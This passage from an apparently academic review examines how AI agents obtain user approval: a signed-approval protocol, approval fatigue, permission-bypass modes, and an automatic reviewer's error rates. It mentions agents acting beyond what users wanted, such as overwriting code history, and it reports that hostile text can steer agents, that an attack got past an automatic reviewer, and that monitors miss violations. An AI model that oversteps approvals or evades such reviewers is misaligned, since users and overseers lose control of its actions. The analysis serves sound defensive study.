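An approval also has to match what the software then does. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, explain how their protocol ensures this. The program that holds the user's credentials, called the custodian, keeps them encrypted and out of the agent's reach. Paying an invoice would work like this:

1. The agent proposes an operation, o, in a standard format that includes the amount and the recipient's account.
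2. The user reviews o on a trusted device and approves it with an authenticator, such as a passkey.
3. The device signs H(o), a short code calculated from o, together with a new value, r, that the custodian has issued for this request. It sends the signed approval to the custodian with the key to unlock the credential.
4. The custodian checks the signature, unlocks the credential and carries out o.
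5. The agent receives only the result.

If the agent changes the amount after the user approves, H(o) no longer matches and the custodian refuses the payment. The agent can't reuse the approval because r is valid for only one request. Hostile text can still make the agent propose a different payment, but the user would have to approve it.

Yu and colleagues define seven security properties and prove that the protocol has six of them under standard cryptographic assumptions. The seventh, keeping credentials secret from an attacker who can read the custodian's memory while it works, requires special hardware. The protocol adds less than a millisecond to each call, not counting the time users take to decide, which was typically 16 to 39 seconds per decision in Hossain and colleagues' study.

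The signature proves what the user approved, but not that they understood it. If the user approved sending report.csv to the auditor, SUDP would ensure the custodian sent exactly that.

### The dispute over asking

The best argument for asking users is that they want different things. Participants in Wu and colleagues' study split almost evenly over whether to share account credentials and employment details, so no default would have suited most of them. People can also catch errors. More participants told the imaginary assistant never to share something when it asked for unnecessary data. Michael and Roesner add that automatic decisions can take control away from users without their knowledge. Users could stop Claude from approving some actions by itself only by blocking the tool completely.

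Critics reply that frequent requests teach people to click yes. Their strongest evidence is Anthropic's experiment, especially the decline over a session. Requests can also lead people to stop checking altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports about agents and files, and in 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking. Some did so to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session.

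Critics also object that approval requests let a company shift blame to the user. The company can say the user accepted the risk by approving the action, even if the request left out information the user needed. The objection is reasonable, but these studies didn't measure whom people or courts hold responsible.

Fatigue doesn't explain every bad approval. Yan gave a third group of 44 people an automatic reviewer that allowed eight of the 18 actions and left the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, for them to decide. They approved 46% of the unrequested actions, slightly more than the 40% approved by people who decided on all 18. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, but reducing the number evidently isn't enough to make people careful.

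An automatic reviewer can also replace the person for most actions. Claude Code's Auto Mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic concedes that Auto Mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. Rehberger's attack on Auto Mode shows that an attacker can study such a reviewer and get past it.

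The two sides' evidence comes from different conditions. People caught many harmful actions when they had a dozen decisions to make and could see the relevant facts, but they usually missed a single dangerous command among dozens of routine ones. This is a reason to save approval requests for rare, serious steps, such as those covered by Google's required confirmations or Apple's new screens, and to use enforced limits for routine actions.

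### What a user's yes can't cover

If three colleagues share a mailbox for invoices and one of them connects an agent to it, only that person sees the consent screen, but the agent can read messages from the other two and from suppliers and customers. On Nissenbaum's view of privacy, being allowed to read those messages doesn't by itself entitle anyone to pass them on. An employer can decide for its staff, but the suppliers and customers have no say and may not know that an agent is involved.

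Users vary in how well they protect other people's privacy. In Wu and colleagues' study, participants withheld a child's name 65% of the time. In Yan's study, about a third of the participants who decided on each action let the agent read private messages it didn't need. Of the 21 proposed systems Michael and Roesner reviewed, only one was designed to keep private data from the company that runs the agent.

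Users also can't consent to instructions they never see. The display Hossain and colleagues designed can reveal the effects of such instructions, because a separate monitor records which files the agent used to make other files. But in their tests the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and the user would have had no warning of the rest. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful actions, the same as with a plain log.

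Auto Mode's reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and judges whether the user authorised the action. It doesn't receive the documents the agent reads, so text in them can't influence it directly. But Anthropic found that in most of the wrongly approved actions it examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes doesn't clearly permit the agent to overwrite their history.

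An approval may no longer be appropriate when it is used later. Michael and Roesner found that old Cowork sessions kept their file permissions when a user reopened them, and that the app offered no way to withdraw those permissions. The recipient's address may also change, or the user may change their mind, while an approved message waits in a queue. Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval only while its original conditions still hold.

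Tools can also change after a user has approved them. Zhou and Zhang describe a proposal called ETDI, in which the provider signs each version of a tool's definition, including the permissions the tool needs. Software could then ask for consent again when the definition changes. But a change in the tool's behaviour wouldn't trigger a new request if the definition stayed the same.
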